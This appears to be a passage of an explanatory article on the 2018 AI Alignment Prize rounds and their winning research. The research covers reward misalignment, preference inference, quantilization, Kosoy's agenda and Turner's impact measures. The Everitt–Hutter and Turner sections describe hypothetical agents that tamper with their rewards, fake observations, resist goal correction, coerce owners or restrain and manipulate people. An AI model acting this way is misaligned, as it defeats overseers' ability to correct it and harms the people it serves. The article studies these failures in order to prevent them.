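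Suppose agent A reasons in a strong mathematical theory and agent B in a weaker one. A can prove that B's theory is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. B can't prove the same about A's theory, because by results that go back to Kurt Gödel, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove even its own soundness, let alone that of a stronger one. So when A announces a conclusion, B has no proof that A's methods are reliable.

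In Mennen's solution, for any reasoning that B needs to rely on, A commits to a third theory that is weak enough for B to prove it sound. For example, the third theory could be ordinary arithmetic. B's theory could be arithmetic plus the statement that arithmetic is sound, and A's theory could add that B's is sound. If A uses only ordinary arithmetic, B can accept whatever A proves.

B also has to know that A has made the commitment. Mennen suggested that A commit quickly, through a decision process short enough for B to simulate in full. To gain B's trust, A gives up conclusions that only its full theory can reach. The judges considered this a neat way of thinking about some problems in decision theory. An expert does something similar when arguing only from premises that the listener already accepts, though a human listener can't normally simulate the expert's decision to do so.

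In the other post, Mennen suggested approaching the problem of learning what people want by starting with the goals of simple agents, where the builder can check the answer. Christiano had suggested much the same in his list of topics. The judges described the proposal as potentially a good step toward aligning real systems. However, a method that works on simple agents may not carry over to people, whose goals nobody has written down.

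### Maxwell's ontology autogeneration

John Maxwell, also unaffiliated, won with a post called *Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration*. An ontology here is the set of concepts a system uses to describe the world. An AI told not to harm people needs concepts that match "harm" and "people". Decades of attempts to write such concepts by hand had gone badly, so Maxwell wanted software to generate them.

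The judges said they were not fans of the overall proposal, but they gave Maxwell $2,000 because they found the accompanying philosophical ideas intriguing. Slepnev's warning about black boxes applies to any plan of this kind, since a machine-made concept of harm might match the human one on every example tried and still differ from it. Maxwell's award also shows that an entrant could win without persuading the judges of a solution.

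## Round two, January to April 2018: five winners and a dispute over paying for work already under way

The second round drew 37 entries, slightly fewer than the first. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) had planned to pay $10,000 but paid $15,000, and this time they ranked all five winners.

| Award | Winner | Work |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Tom Everitt (Australian National University and DeepMind) and Marcus Hutter (Australian National University) | A long report on misalignment in reinforcement learning |
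| $4,000 | Scott Garrabrant (MIRI) | Several LessWrong posts |
| $3,000 | Stuart Armstrong (Future of Humanity Institute) | *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* and other posts |
| $2,000 | Vanessa Kosoy (MIRI) | *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* |
| $1,000 | Alex Zhu (unaffiliated) | Several LessWrong posts |

### Everitt and Hutter on how reward goes wrong

The judges liked the winning report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), because it was detailed and rigorous and tied together a lot of earlier work. The version dated June 22, revised after the award, starts from an agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent receives a stream of percepts, each usually an observation and a reward, and chooses every action based on its whole history of actions and percepts. It is Bayesian, meaning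 that it assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses about how the world works and updates those probabilities as percepts arrive. It then picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Practical systems rarely reason this well, but Everitt and Hutter expect them to come closer to it as they become more intelligent.

An agent is part of the world it acts on, so its actions can change its own reward function. Textbook models of reinforcement learning usually leave this out.

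Everitt and Hutter define misalignment as the average absolute gap between the agent's utility and its designer's, over the histories that the agent's behavior actually produces. It follows that

designer's expected utility ≥ agent's expected utility − misalignment

If an agent averages 10 by its own measure, the designer gets at least 7 when the misalignment is 3, but could end up at −20 when it is 30. A LessWrong reader who took notes on the paper thought this definition compared the wrong things. Two utility functions can recommend the same policy and still show a gap because one varies more than the other. A gap of zero under one policy also doesn't mean the agent would choose that policy. The June version puts both functions on a common scale, which deals with the difference in spread but not with the choice of policy.

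Everitt and Hutter look for sources of misalignment by drawing a causal diagram for each of three ways of supplying reward. They ask whether each part of a diagram could be wrong or misleading from the start, and whether the agent could tamper with it.

When designers program the reward function in advance, the agent may go after the reward directly. In one hypothetical case, an automated system administrator notices that a variable in memory tracks its reward perfectly. It raises the variable and encrypts the computer so that nobody can lower it. An agent might also replace its reward function through a fake software update. A surveillance system that earns reward for low crime might black out its own cameras. The designers may also have chosen the wrong function. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a real agent found that it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets than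 by finishing the race.

The main remedy for tampering with the reward is what Everitt and Hutter call simulation optimization. An ordinary agent tries to maximize the rewards that will arrive, while a simulation optimizer imagines a future and grades it with the reward function it has now:

- ordinary agent: maximize the sum of γᵏ · rₖ
- simulation optimizer: maximize the sum of γᵏ · Rₜ(actions and observations up to step k)

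Here γ is the discount factor, rₖ is the reward that arrives at step k, and Rₜ is the current reward function. The hacked variable will deliver a huge rₖ, so the ordinary administrator gains by hacking it. The simulation optimizer doesn't, because Rₜ gives a low score to a future in which the computer is useless. It can still gain by faking its observations, since Rₜ scores only those. The method also needs an agent with an explicit model of the world. Engineers at the time often preferred model-free agents, which learn how much reward to expect from an action without modeling its consequences, and Everitt and Hutter knew of no way to apply the method to them.

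Designers must also decide whether the agent should consider, when planning, that its goals might change. An agent that does will protect its goals from hackers, but also from designers who want to correct them. An agent that ignores the possibility won't resist correction, but it may damage its goals by accident. Any agents it has built to help it may also keep pursuing the old goals after the designers have corrected its own.

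Having a person give the reward directly does not help much. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose owner sends it rewards using a remote control secured by fingerprint and encryption. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward is less than the maximum.

They prefer an arrangement in which a person supplies data, such as demonstrations or comparisons, and a learned reward predictor turns the data into rewards for the agent. But the agent may tamper with the data. For example, an AI that runs a city and learns its residents' wishes through a web form might discover that it can fill in the form itself. It would soon use the form to approve all its own actions, including this tampering.

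| Source of misalignment | Remedy | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tampers with its reward or reward function | Simulation optimization | The agent needs an explicit model of the world |
| The agent fakes its observations | A person keeps correcting the predictor, and the agent plans only through its original sensors and actions | Both remedies are partial |
| The designers chose the wrong reward function | The predictor keeps learning from a person | The predictor has to interpret the data correctly |
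| The agent supplies false data to earn more later | The agent's plans get no credit for changing the data | Each way of doing this has its own cost |
| Corrupted data encourages the behavior that corrupted it | Data about situations other than the present one | Nobody knows how rich the data must be |

Several methods give the agent no credit for changing the data. It can grade imagined futures with the predictor as trained so far and ignore any data still to come. But if such an agent also foresees changes in its goals, it will have an incentive to stop the person from supplying more data. Alternatively, it can grade futures with the data it would have received under a fixed default policy, because its actual behavior can't affect that data. A single Bayesian reasoner that combines agent and predictor also has no incentive to manipulate the data, because it can't expect its own beliefs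 to move in a direction it chooses. If it already knew what data a trick would produce, it would learn nothing from the data.

Everitt and Hutter call data about situations other than the present one decoupled. A press of the reward button is not decoupled, because it only rates what is happening now, so a robot that has seized the button will learn that seizing it was very good. By contrast, the predictor can learn about theft from a story in which somebody steals and the narrator disapproves, before the agent has stolen anything, and can check the story against other evidence. Everitt and others had earlier proved that sufficiently rich decoupled data makes it possible to recover the true utility function even when some of the data is corrupt.

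The reader with the notes doubted that this dealt with the underlying problem of predicting the value of situations unlike any in the data. Even if designers tell an agent about every normal state of the world, and tell it stories about unseen ones, it may still go wrong in a state that nobody mentioned. How the agent interprets the data matters as well as which data it gets. The same reader had a good objection to default policies. If the default is to do nothing, the agent will imagine its programmers looking confused and trying to fix it, and will learn from that.

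Everitt thanked the reader and promised an update, but the June version doesn't answer the point about novel situations. It makes correct learning depend on rich enough data but doesn't explain how to ensure this. The text is also unfinished, and a sentence about how decoupled data can fail breaks off in the middle. In 2019 Everitt and Hutter replaced the report with a paper on reward tampering. Their remedies mostly remove an agent's reasons to cheat, which is useful but doesn't ensure that the agent has learned the right thing.

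### Armstrong on why behavior is not enough

Stuart Armstrong worked on what an AI should learn. In the post the judges singled out, he tried to turn one person's contradictory preferences into a consistent reward function, and would accept one that was merely adequate. The judges wrote that human values can be under-defined in many ways and that Armstrong had been very productive at finding these gaps and suggesting workarounds.

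One of these ways was the subject of a paper published shortly before the round opened. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R, which encodes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The person's behavior, or policy, is π = p(R). An observer who knows π perfectly still has to work out both R and p.

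This is impossible without further assumptions, because any reward function fits any behavior if the planner is strange enough. Consider someone who keeps saying she wants to quit smoking and keeps smoking. The natural reading is that she wants to quit and lacks willpower, but at least four others predict exactly the same behavior:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner produces this behavior whatever she wants.
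- She wants to do precisely what she does at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid precisely what she does at every moment, and is perfectly irrational.
- She wants the opposite of everything in the natural reading, and her planner reverses every want before acting on it.

More observation can't help, since the observer already predicts her behavior perfectly. Whatever policy an AI follows on her behalf, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

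Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward function. A program can run the natural reading's planner to get the behavior, then build any of the first three alternatives with a few more lines of code, such as "reward whatever she does." These three readings are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a couple of minus signs, so the fourth alternative is about as simple as the natural reading.

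The natural reading is probably more complicated than the first three, because it includes facts about her errors that can't be determined from her behavior alone. For example, studies of anchoring found that irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to state how much of each purchase was a mistake. Asking her wouldn't settle this, because people's own judgments differ between cultures and even change with the order of the questions.

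Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but label it a conjecture. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the natural reading has a one-character name. The proof that the alternatives are simple covers only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) states the result as a claim that a reward function and planner together contain strictly more information than the behavior they produce. It then assumes that someone who knows both the planner and the behavior can deduce the preferences. That is plausible for people but not for every planner, since a planner that ignores the reward function produces the same behavior for all of them.

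Christiano had asked, in his list of topics, for a way to infer what a person wants from unlimited data, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed why the data alone isn't enough. People can tell fairly well what others want, and often agree about it, so they must share assumptions about which wants are sensible and which mistakes are normal. Designers will have to build such assumptions into their systems. They commonly assumed that people act rationally apart from random errors, but a system that relies on this will infer that people who repeatedly make the same mistake want the result.

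### Kosoy on limiting how hard an agent optimizes

If designers can't be sure they have the right goal, they can at least stop the agent from pursuing it to extremes. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in 2015, called quantilization. A quantilizer needs a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a competent person might take and how often they would take each one. It ranks these actions by estimated utility, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original frequencies.

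Suppose q is 0.01. The quantilizer discards 99% of the base distribution and scales up the rest by a factor of 100, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. In general, if the base distribution gives action a the probability b(a), the quantilizer gives it at most b(a)/q. Let C(a) be the hidden cost of the action, which is never negative. Then

expected cost = sum of (probability of a) · C(a) ≤ sum of (b(a)/q) · C(a) = (1/q) · (expected cost under the base distribution)

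If the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.001, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. For instance, if a person's actions cause a disaster once in a thousand times, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is among the top 1%, which could happen if the utility estimate overrates those actions. The designers need to know only that the trusted person rarely takes dangerous actions, not which actions those are.

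Making q ten times smaller makes the guarantee ten times weaker. At q = 0.001 the bound on the chance of disaster is 1, which is no guarantee at all. The gain from a smaller q depends on the spread of the estimates. If these follow a normal distribution, the top 1% of actions average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that took the best-looking action might do better still, but there would be no bound on the hidden harm. This risk is the extremal form of Goodhart's law from the first round, and quantilization limits the damage by keeping the agent near behavior that people have already tried.

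Repeated decisions complicate this. If an agent with q = 0.01 quantilizes each of three choices separately, a sequence of choices can become up to a million times more likely than it would be for the trusted person. Taylor had considered decisions that don't affect one another, but Kosoy's entry covers finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and actions and in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An early choice can then lead the agent into states that the trusted person rarely reaches.

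Kosoy therefore compares how much time each policy spends in each state, with later time counting for less. Suppose that every state carries a hidden penalty and that the penalties average at most η under the trusted policy. An adversary who wanted to hurt the agent would put the whole penalty on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the trusted policy. The reward that a policy can guarantee is therefore

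average reward − η · (largest ratio of the agent's time in a state to the trusted policy's time there)

The quantilal policy maximizes this. If the trusted policy spends 1% of its time in some state and the agent spends 20% there, the ratio is 20. With η = 0.01, the agent's guaranteed reward falls by 0.2. The trusted policy has a ratio of 1 everywhere and loses 0.01, so the new policy is worth adopting only if it earns at least 0.19 more. The agent can't visit any state that the trusted policy never visits.

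The quantilal policy usually has to choose at random among actions, whereas an ordinary optimal policy need not. With the usual form of discounting, it depends only on the present state. Kosoy also found an algorithm that approximates the policy to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the problem grows. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, April 12, 2018) removed the need for approximation. A cautious policy of this kind is therefore not fundamentally harder to compute than an ordinary optimal one. The judges were glad to see a rigorous treatment.

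The agent must already know how its environment works. Kosoy hoped to remove that assumption by combining the method with delegative reinforcement learning, so that the advisor would supply the trusted policy. The need for a trusted policy is harder to remove. In practice developers would probably train a model to imitate a person, and *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* explains why that may not be good enough. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out many actions that the person would never take, so it gives each some probability, and an agent seeking reward can exploit this. The paper's results concern a penalty for departing from the imitator, but a quantilizer has a related weakness. If the imitator gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a disastrous action that the person would never take, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it once in a hundred times.

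### Garrabrant's and Zhu's short posts

The judges considered each of Garrabrant's posts a small but noticeable step forward and their combined contribution sizeable. He wrote several short pieces on LessWrong during these weeks. In *Robustness to Scale*, he argued that a plan for an AI system should work, or at least fail gracefully, if the system turns out more or less capable than its designers expected. A plan that relies on the system overlooking a loophole will break as the system gets smarter. A plan that relies on the system understanding people very well may break if the system is less capable than that requires. Problems can also arise when one part of a system becomes more capable than another. In a footnote, Everitt and Hutter give the example of a self-improving agent that would probably not improve its reward predictor and might end up able to outsmart it.

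*Sources of Intuitions and Data on AGI* describes what researchers could reason from in 2018, when nobody had a smarter-than-human system to experiment on. Garrabrant identified four substitutes: existing machine-learning systems, individual humans, groups of people and abstract mathematical models.

*Don't Condition on No Catastrophes* objects to a habit among forecasters of asking when advanced AI will arrive, assuming that civilization doesn't collapse first. The assumption distorts the answer. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 20 years or in 100, with an even chance of collapse between those dates. Assuming no collapse excludes half of the late cases, which raises the probability of early arrival from one half to two thirds, even though AI research is no faster.

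Alex Zhu's posts were more philosophical. The judges liked how Zhu framed several problems and noted that the posts had started a surprising amount of good discussion. In *Metaphilosophical competence can't be disentangled from alignment*, Zhu imagined a button that would make one person of your choice enormously more powerful. Most people would be reluctant to press it even for someone decent, because a person with good values can still act on bad philosophy. An AI with human values could also do this.

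In another post, Zhu described a superintelligent messiah whose followers could correct it at any time but never want to, because it so strongly influences what they believe. That is a problem for anyone hoping corrigibility will be enough. A third post suggested thinking of a misaligned AI as a well-meaning assistant whose mind works very differently from its employer's, rather than as an enemy. These posts didn't give researchers a method, but the prize also paid for new ways of thinking about a problem.

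### Whether to pay for work already under way

One commenter on the results didn't see the point of giving the first prize to "an already-in-the-works 67 page paper" if the aim was to stimulate work that would not otherwise have happened. The prize is very unlikely to have prompted the paper, since the entry period lasted eleven weeks and the paper drew on several years of its authors' earlier research.

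Christiano replied that his long-term goal was a world in which good alignment work is consistently funded and the people doing it have plenty of money. Paying only for counterfactual work would "save" money, he wrote, in the sense that he would have it instead of a researcher. He also expected it to harm the contest, because every winner would need to look as though the prize might have made the difference, and it would become very hard to tell when it had. He already wished there were less implicit pressure of this kind. One commenter, on reflection, strongly agreed that such pressure harms motivation.

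One commenter thought organizers should reward output, and compared this to how forecasters should train. Forecasters who want to be well calibrated, so that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, should try to improve a score that measures overall accuracy and treat fixing poor calibration as one way to raise it. Another commenter understood the prize as a way to make alignment work more prestigious, which requires only that people trust the judges to choose the most useful work. A third would ideally have selected for both usefulness and counterfactual impact, but thought this was hard to do without odd side effects, and suggested spending an hour or two on the problem and otherwise just rewarding quality.

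The objector accepted that it was hard to select for work that wouldn't have been done without the prize, but thought this winner was a clear case of work that would have been. One of the organizers answered that the rules didn't exclude such work and asked how to word a rule that would. The objector didn't want a written rule because of Goodhart's law. Contestants could game one, so the objector thought the organizers should keep the rules to a minimum and use their judgment for the rest, without explaining it.

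Christiano's worry about pretense is well founded, because usually only the author knows what would have happened without the prize. A rule against work in progress would have given people a reason to hide their drafts, even though the organizers wanted to see drafts early and comment on them. It would also have excluded some work that the prize did bring about, such as the taxonomy Garrabrant finished because of the first round.

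The award also disadvantaged the other winners less than it might seem. Their four prizes add up to the $10,000 that the organizers had promised, so the judges paid Everitt and Hutter without using any of that minimum. But without the award to Everitt and Hutter, someone else would have had first place and the attention that came with it. Everitt wrote that the recognition mattered more than the money. The award also brought the paper a careful reader, whose notes on it began by reporting that it had won.

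Christiano's hope of consistent funding is a weaker defense of this contest. Spread over 37 entries, $15,000 comes to about $400 each, which would not support anyone while they wrote one. A researcher with a salary can risk winning nothing, but someone who would have to give up paid work can't afford to. The comparison with forecasting fails for a similar reason. A good accuracy score automatically rewards calibration, but a prize for the best output doesn't necessarily reward work that the prize caused. It may instead favor work that would have been done anyway, since the people with the most time to produce excellent work are often already paid to do it.

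Nobody in the thread suggested a test based on facts the organizers could check, such as reserving part of the money for people without a job in alignment. Such a test would have been crude and would have missed cases like Garrabrant's, but it would have left entrants much less room to pretend.

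## Round three, April to July 2018: a research agenda and a student's work on side effects

Only 12 people entered the third round. On July 15, 2018, Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced two winners. Vanessa Kosoy, who had won money in both earlier rounds, got $7,500 for *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*. Alexander Turner, a student who was new to the field, got $2,500 for two posts about side effects. This was the first round in which the organizers paid no more than they had promised.

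### Why Kosoy wants a theory of learning agents

Kosoy's essay explains why she had been proving the theorems that won her the earlier prizes, and it proves no new ones. Her premise is that a solution to alignment needs a mathematical theory whose assumptions researchers have either proved or backed with strong evidence. People may get only one try with a very capable AI, so they will have little experience to check their assumptions against. Without a theory, they can't tell how much of their experience with weaker systems carries over. Kosoy still wanted as much testing as possible as an extra layer of defense.

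The theory is about agents that pursue goals in an environment they don't fully know. Reinforcement learning theorists already study such agents and try to prove that their regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy, stays small. If the score the agent tries to maximize reflects what people want, then a bound on regret also guarantees alignment. That condition is hard to meet, and much of the agenda is about how an agent could learn the right score when nobody can write it down.

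One commenter doubted that intelligence is simple enough to have a theory of, since evolution built the human brain by trial and error. Kosoy answered that people evolved in one kind of environment and went on to land on the moon, which would be a strange coincidence if intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks. Another view in the thread was that intelligence is a large collection of tricks that each help with a fairly broad range of tasks, just as the human body has many useful features and no simple core. Kosoy thought the body did have a core, a spine and jointed limbs, and that the rest made it more efficient. She was more confident that a theory of intelligence was possible than that a strong AI could run on simple principles.

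### The agenda's questions

Kosoy begins by asking what general intelligence is, starting from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer could run it, and it has trouble with a world that contains other agents like itself, because an agent can't fully simulate another that is simulating it.

She proposed to let agents use incomplete models. An incomplete model is a set of possible environments, and the agent judges a policy by the worst of them:

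value of a policy = lowest expected utility across the environments in the set

Suppose an agent deals with a partner too complicated to simulate, and knows only that the partner keeps between 30% and 80% of its promises. If the agent trusts the partner, it gets 10 when the partner keeps its promise and nothing otherwise. If it refuses, it always gets 4. Trusting guarantees an expected value of only 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent refuses. If it learns that the partner keeps at least half its promises, the guarantee rises to 5, and the agent starts to trust the partner without needing an exact prediction.

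Kosoy next discussed traps, the irreversible mistakes that her delegative agent avoids by asking an advisor. Humanity as a whole had no advisor, so she wanted to know how it has survived. She guessed that it has survived because a small group would find it hard to push everyone into a trap. A commenter replied that people avoid traps by thinking, and gave nuclear war as an example. An agent that acts on randomly drawn hypotheses, and gives a 5% chance to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial, would have a 5% chance of starting one in each stretch of learning. Kosoy thought the agent would probably discard that hypothesis first, because its initial peaceful policy would lose value fastest if the hypothesis were true.

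The commenter preferred to give up such guarantees and build an agent with good starting beliefs about our world. Kosoy objected that such an agent can be too timid. If it thinks that lifting its left arm might send it to hell, it will never lift the arm and never find out otherwise. The two disagreed, with no proof on either side, about whether it is worth asking for good performance in nearly every environment when the first experiment in some of them would harm the agent.

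The second part of the agenda is about learning what people value. People can convey their values by supplying rewards, explaining them in ordinary language or demonstrating them, but each method has limits. Kosoy imagined being offered an even $100 bet that she could beat Garry Kasparov at chess. She would refuse, and an AI watching her couldn't tell whether she expected to lose, disliked chess or didn't want the money.

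Her remedy, which she called learning by teaching, is to let the person learn from the AI. A human advisor gives advice to a human operator, who acts on the world. The AI watches them, and may then take over the advisor's job or the operator's. By trying out advice and seeing what the operator does with it, the AI can learn about goals the operator couldn't have reached alone. Some advice could corrupt the operator, so the AI first has to learn from the advisor what is safe to say.

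Jessica Taylor pointed out that an advisor who acts sensibly alone might not do so after taking over from an AI halfway through a plan, such as building a nuclear reactor that the advisor doesn't understand. Kosoy updated the essay with a possible answer, in which the advisor would keep a diary of their reasoning and an AI that learned from the advisor would have to keep one too. An advisor wouldn't build a reactor without explaining how it works, so neither would the AI. Taylor thought this amounted to requiring the AI's reasoning to be transparent. Kosoy partly agreed, but hoped that transparency would follow from the learning method without a separate technique.

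The third part deals with what Kosoy calls daemons, harmful agents that arise inside an AI's reasoning. In one scenario Christiano had described, an AI might consider the hypothesis that it lives in a hostile superintelligence's simulation, one that looks exactly like Earth until some decisive moment. Under Kosoy's scheme, the AI would ask its advisor at that moment, because what is safe would depend on whether it was in the simulation or on Earth. The advisor would behave like someone on Earth, and the AI would drop the simulation hypothesis. This could still fail if the AI considered the simulation overwhelmingly more likely than Earth.

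Kosoy gave low priority to the last part, on AI systems that improve themselves. She suggested treating self-modification as a possible trap, so that the AI would propose and explain each change and let the advisor decide.

The judges found the essay much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject. Most of all, they liked that it explained why Kosoy had chosen these problems "in concrete enough ways to encourage productive debate and disagreement". A theorem alone rarely does this, because someone who doubts that any advisor avoids every trap can accept the proof of Kosoy's first-round regret bound and still not know whether she has an answer to that doubt. In the agenda, Kosoy explained to skeptics what the bound was for, and Taylor's objection led to a change in the text.

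### The agenda since 2018

Incomplete models turned out to be the most productive part of the agenda. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed them into a theory they call infra-Bayesianism and began publishing it in 2020. In *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, Kosoy reported new results and explained why some hoped-for guarantees are impossible. For example, suppose an agent earns reward only after entering a 20-digit binary password. The agent needs about half a million guesses on average, even though the password contains only 20 bits of information, because each wrong guess rules out only one password.

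The 2023 version also describes a hypothetical alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy designed to learn a user's values reliably and act on them. Kosoy also disputed Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behavior alone doesn't reveal goals, and offered a conjecture about when a policy determines its utility function. A reader asked whether one could change the utility function in situations the best policy never reaches and still leave that policy the best. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested fixes.

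Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time, and wrote that most of the work remained. One reviewer on LessWrong thought the agenda would matter more as AI systems took over alignment research, because somebody has to decide what those systems should work on. Another liked its elegance but expected more from approaches that rely on automated research.

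Research was still active in 2026. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers models that assign a set of probability distributions to each decision instead of a single one. Its funders included MIRI and the British government's Advanced Research + Invention Agency. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares agents of this kind with ordinary ones. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) cites both versions of the agenda. Bandits are problems in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, so they are much simpler than the real world. The paper fits the order of work that Kosoy set out in 2018, which was to find out what an agent can learn and then whether it can do the computation in a reasonable time.

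Few people do this work. Kosoy leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) while studying for a doctorate at the Technion in Israel. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her request on the website Manifund for money to hire CORAL's third researcher, raised nothing. She has also tried to train others through recorded lectures for participants in a 2024 mentoring program and, according to the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, a call for new mentees in January 2026. A later review of the 2023 post described a shortage of competent researchers, with more problems ready to work on than people to work on them.

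### Turner's list of permitted changes

Turner worked on the side-effect problem. For example, a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because the reward depends only on the box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything else that the robot should leave alone.

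One approach is to penalize all change, for instance by adding up how far every particle has moved. Such a measure can treat mending a vase as no better than breaking it. It can also produce what researchers call offsetting. A robot rewarded for saving a falling vase might collect the reward and then smash the vase, because the world then looks more like it would have without the robot.

In *Worrying about the Vase*, which he posted as TurnTrout on June 16, Turner proposed to list a few permitted changes and penalize all others. He called this whitelisting. It works as follows:

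1. The agent divides what it sees into objects and estimates how likely each one is to be a vase, a heap of shards, a box and so on.
2. A supervisor shows it examples of acceptable changes, perhaps on video. The agent records each as a pair, such as "shards to vase". Order matters, so this pair doesn't permit the agent to turn a vase into shards.
3. After each action, the agent checks how its estimates have changed. Any probability that has moved between two classes counts toward the penalty unless the pair is on the list.
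4. The agent subtracts the penalty from its reward.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that an object is a vase and 10% sure that it is shards. After a collision these figures are reversed, so a probability of 0.8 has moved from vase to shards. If the designer multiplies this by 10, the penalty is 8. If the short route earns 5 but breaks the vase, the agent is left with 5 − 8 = −3, so it takes a detour that earns 4.

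Turner tested this in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, each at most five squares by five, where agents earned reward for reaching a goal quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. With reasonable noise in its perception, the whitelisting agent completed every world without breaking anything, though it failed some worlds when the noise was high. The worlds were very simple, and the simulation supplied the object classes that a real robot would have to recognize for itself.

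Turner listed many weaknesses. An agent could wipe a hard drive with a magnet without penalty, because the drive would still look like a drive. If it came to see a floor as a collection of separate tiles, it might no longer count pulling them up as a change. A reader added that examples don't show how far a permission extends. Someone who lets a robot paint red tiles blue probably wouldn't mind if it painted them yellow, but an AI that may turn traffic lights from red to green shouldn't conclude that it may also turn them from green to red.

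Abram Demski of MIRI objected more broadly that a method suited to household robots but not to very intelligent systems could draw money and attention away from the harder problem and give people a false sense of security. Turner answered that he had pointed out where the method would break down, and that this might get people who worked on present-day systems interested in the long-term problem. Demski later apologized for his tone, writing that antagonizing newcomers was a poor way to create a good research atmosphere. The judges said they were especially happy with how much good discussion Turner's posts had started.

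### Agents that stop other people

Demski considered clinginess the most damning weakness of whitelisting, and Turner had pointed it out himself. A clingy agent tries to stop other people's changes as well as its own, because it is penalized for what happens to the vase no matter who is responsible.

If the agent in the example above takes the detour while a visitor knocks over the vase, a probability of 0.8 still moves from vase to shards. The agent is still penalized 8 and ends with 4 − 8 = −4. Without the visitor, it would have ended with 4, so it would give up as much as 8 to prevent the accident, perhaps by locking the visitor out. A safeguard like this could make a well-behaved AI dangerous, because a powerful agent might put everything it could reach, including people, into some kind of protective storage.

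The obvious remedy is to penalize the agent only for changes that would not have happened if it had done nothing. If the visitor would have broken the vase anyway, the penalty becomes 8 − 8 = 0. Turner saw that this fails when people react to the agent. For example, the agent might move the vase to a table, and the visitor, who couldn't reach it before, might then decide to smash it. The vase would have survived if the agent had done nothing, so the agent receives a penalty of 8 for the visitor's decision.

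Turner's second post, *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, appeared on June 30, the last day for entries. It proposed a rule meant to penalize an agent once for each of its own effects and never for other people's. For each step of its plan, the agent simulates one future in which it stops just before that step and another in which it stops just after. The rule penalizes changes that occur in the second future but not the first, provided they also occur when the agent carries out the whole plan. Without that last condition, the rule would penalize an agent for breaking a vase that it pushed off a table and then caught.

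| What happens to the vase | Plain whitelist | Compared with doing nothing | Turner's rule, as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks it, with nobody else there | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A visitor breaks it and would have done so anyway | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent moves it and a visitor chooses to smash it | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The agent threatens a visitor, who smashes it | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The last row shows the drawback, which is that an agent that wants the vase broken can make a person break it without being penalized. Turner thought impact measures might have to either penalize the agent for what people do, which gives it a reason to restrain them, or ignore what people do, which gives it a reason to use them.

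Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, wasn't sure the first half of this was right. She argued that freezing people in place is a very large effect, so a good measure might penalize it enough to deter the agent. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset.

Krakovna also asked about delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will smash it a few steps later, the vase is on the belt in both futures being compared at the moment of the crash, so the agent gets no penalty. Turner explained that the simulations were supposed to continue past each step, so the penalty for putting the vase there would include the crash. He had noticed after the deadline that the post didn't make this clear, but hadn't felt comfortable editing it.

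This answer makes it harder to see how people could be exempt. In a simulation, a visitor smashing a vase that the agent has moved is a later consequence of the move, just as the crash is. To penalize only one of them, the agent must know which later events are somebody's free choice. Turner had assumed that the agent could identify everyone else who makes choices, but identifying them doesn't distinguish a free choice from one made at gunpoint. He ended the post more pessimistic about finding a concise rule that avoids difficult value judgments about acceptable influence. By September he had moved on to a different impact measure, attainable utility preservation.

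## Round four, July to December 2018: Embedded Agency, attainable utility and two critical entries

The last round had the fewest entries and the largest payout. Mowshowitz and Slepnev received 10 entries, chose four winners and paid out $20,000, twice what they had promised. Unlike in earlier rounds, they gave no reasons for their choices when they announced the results on January 20, 2019.

Two entries won first prizes of $7,500 each. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both of MIRI, shared one for *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts. Alexander Turner won the other for *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*. Ryan Carey won $2,500 for *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility*, and Wei Dai won the same amount for two short posts, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*.

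### Agents inside the world they act on

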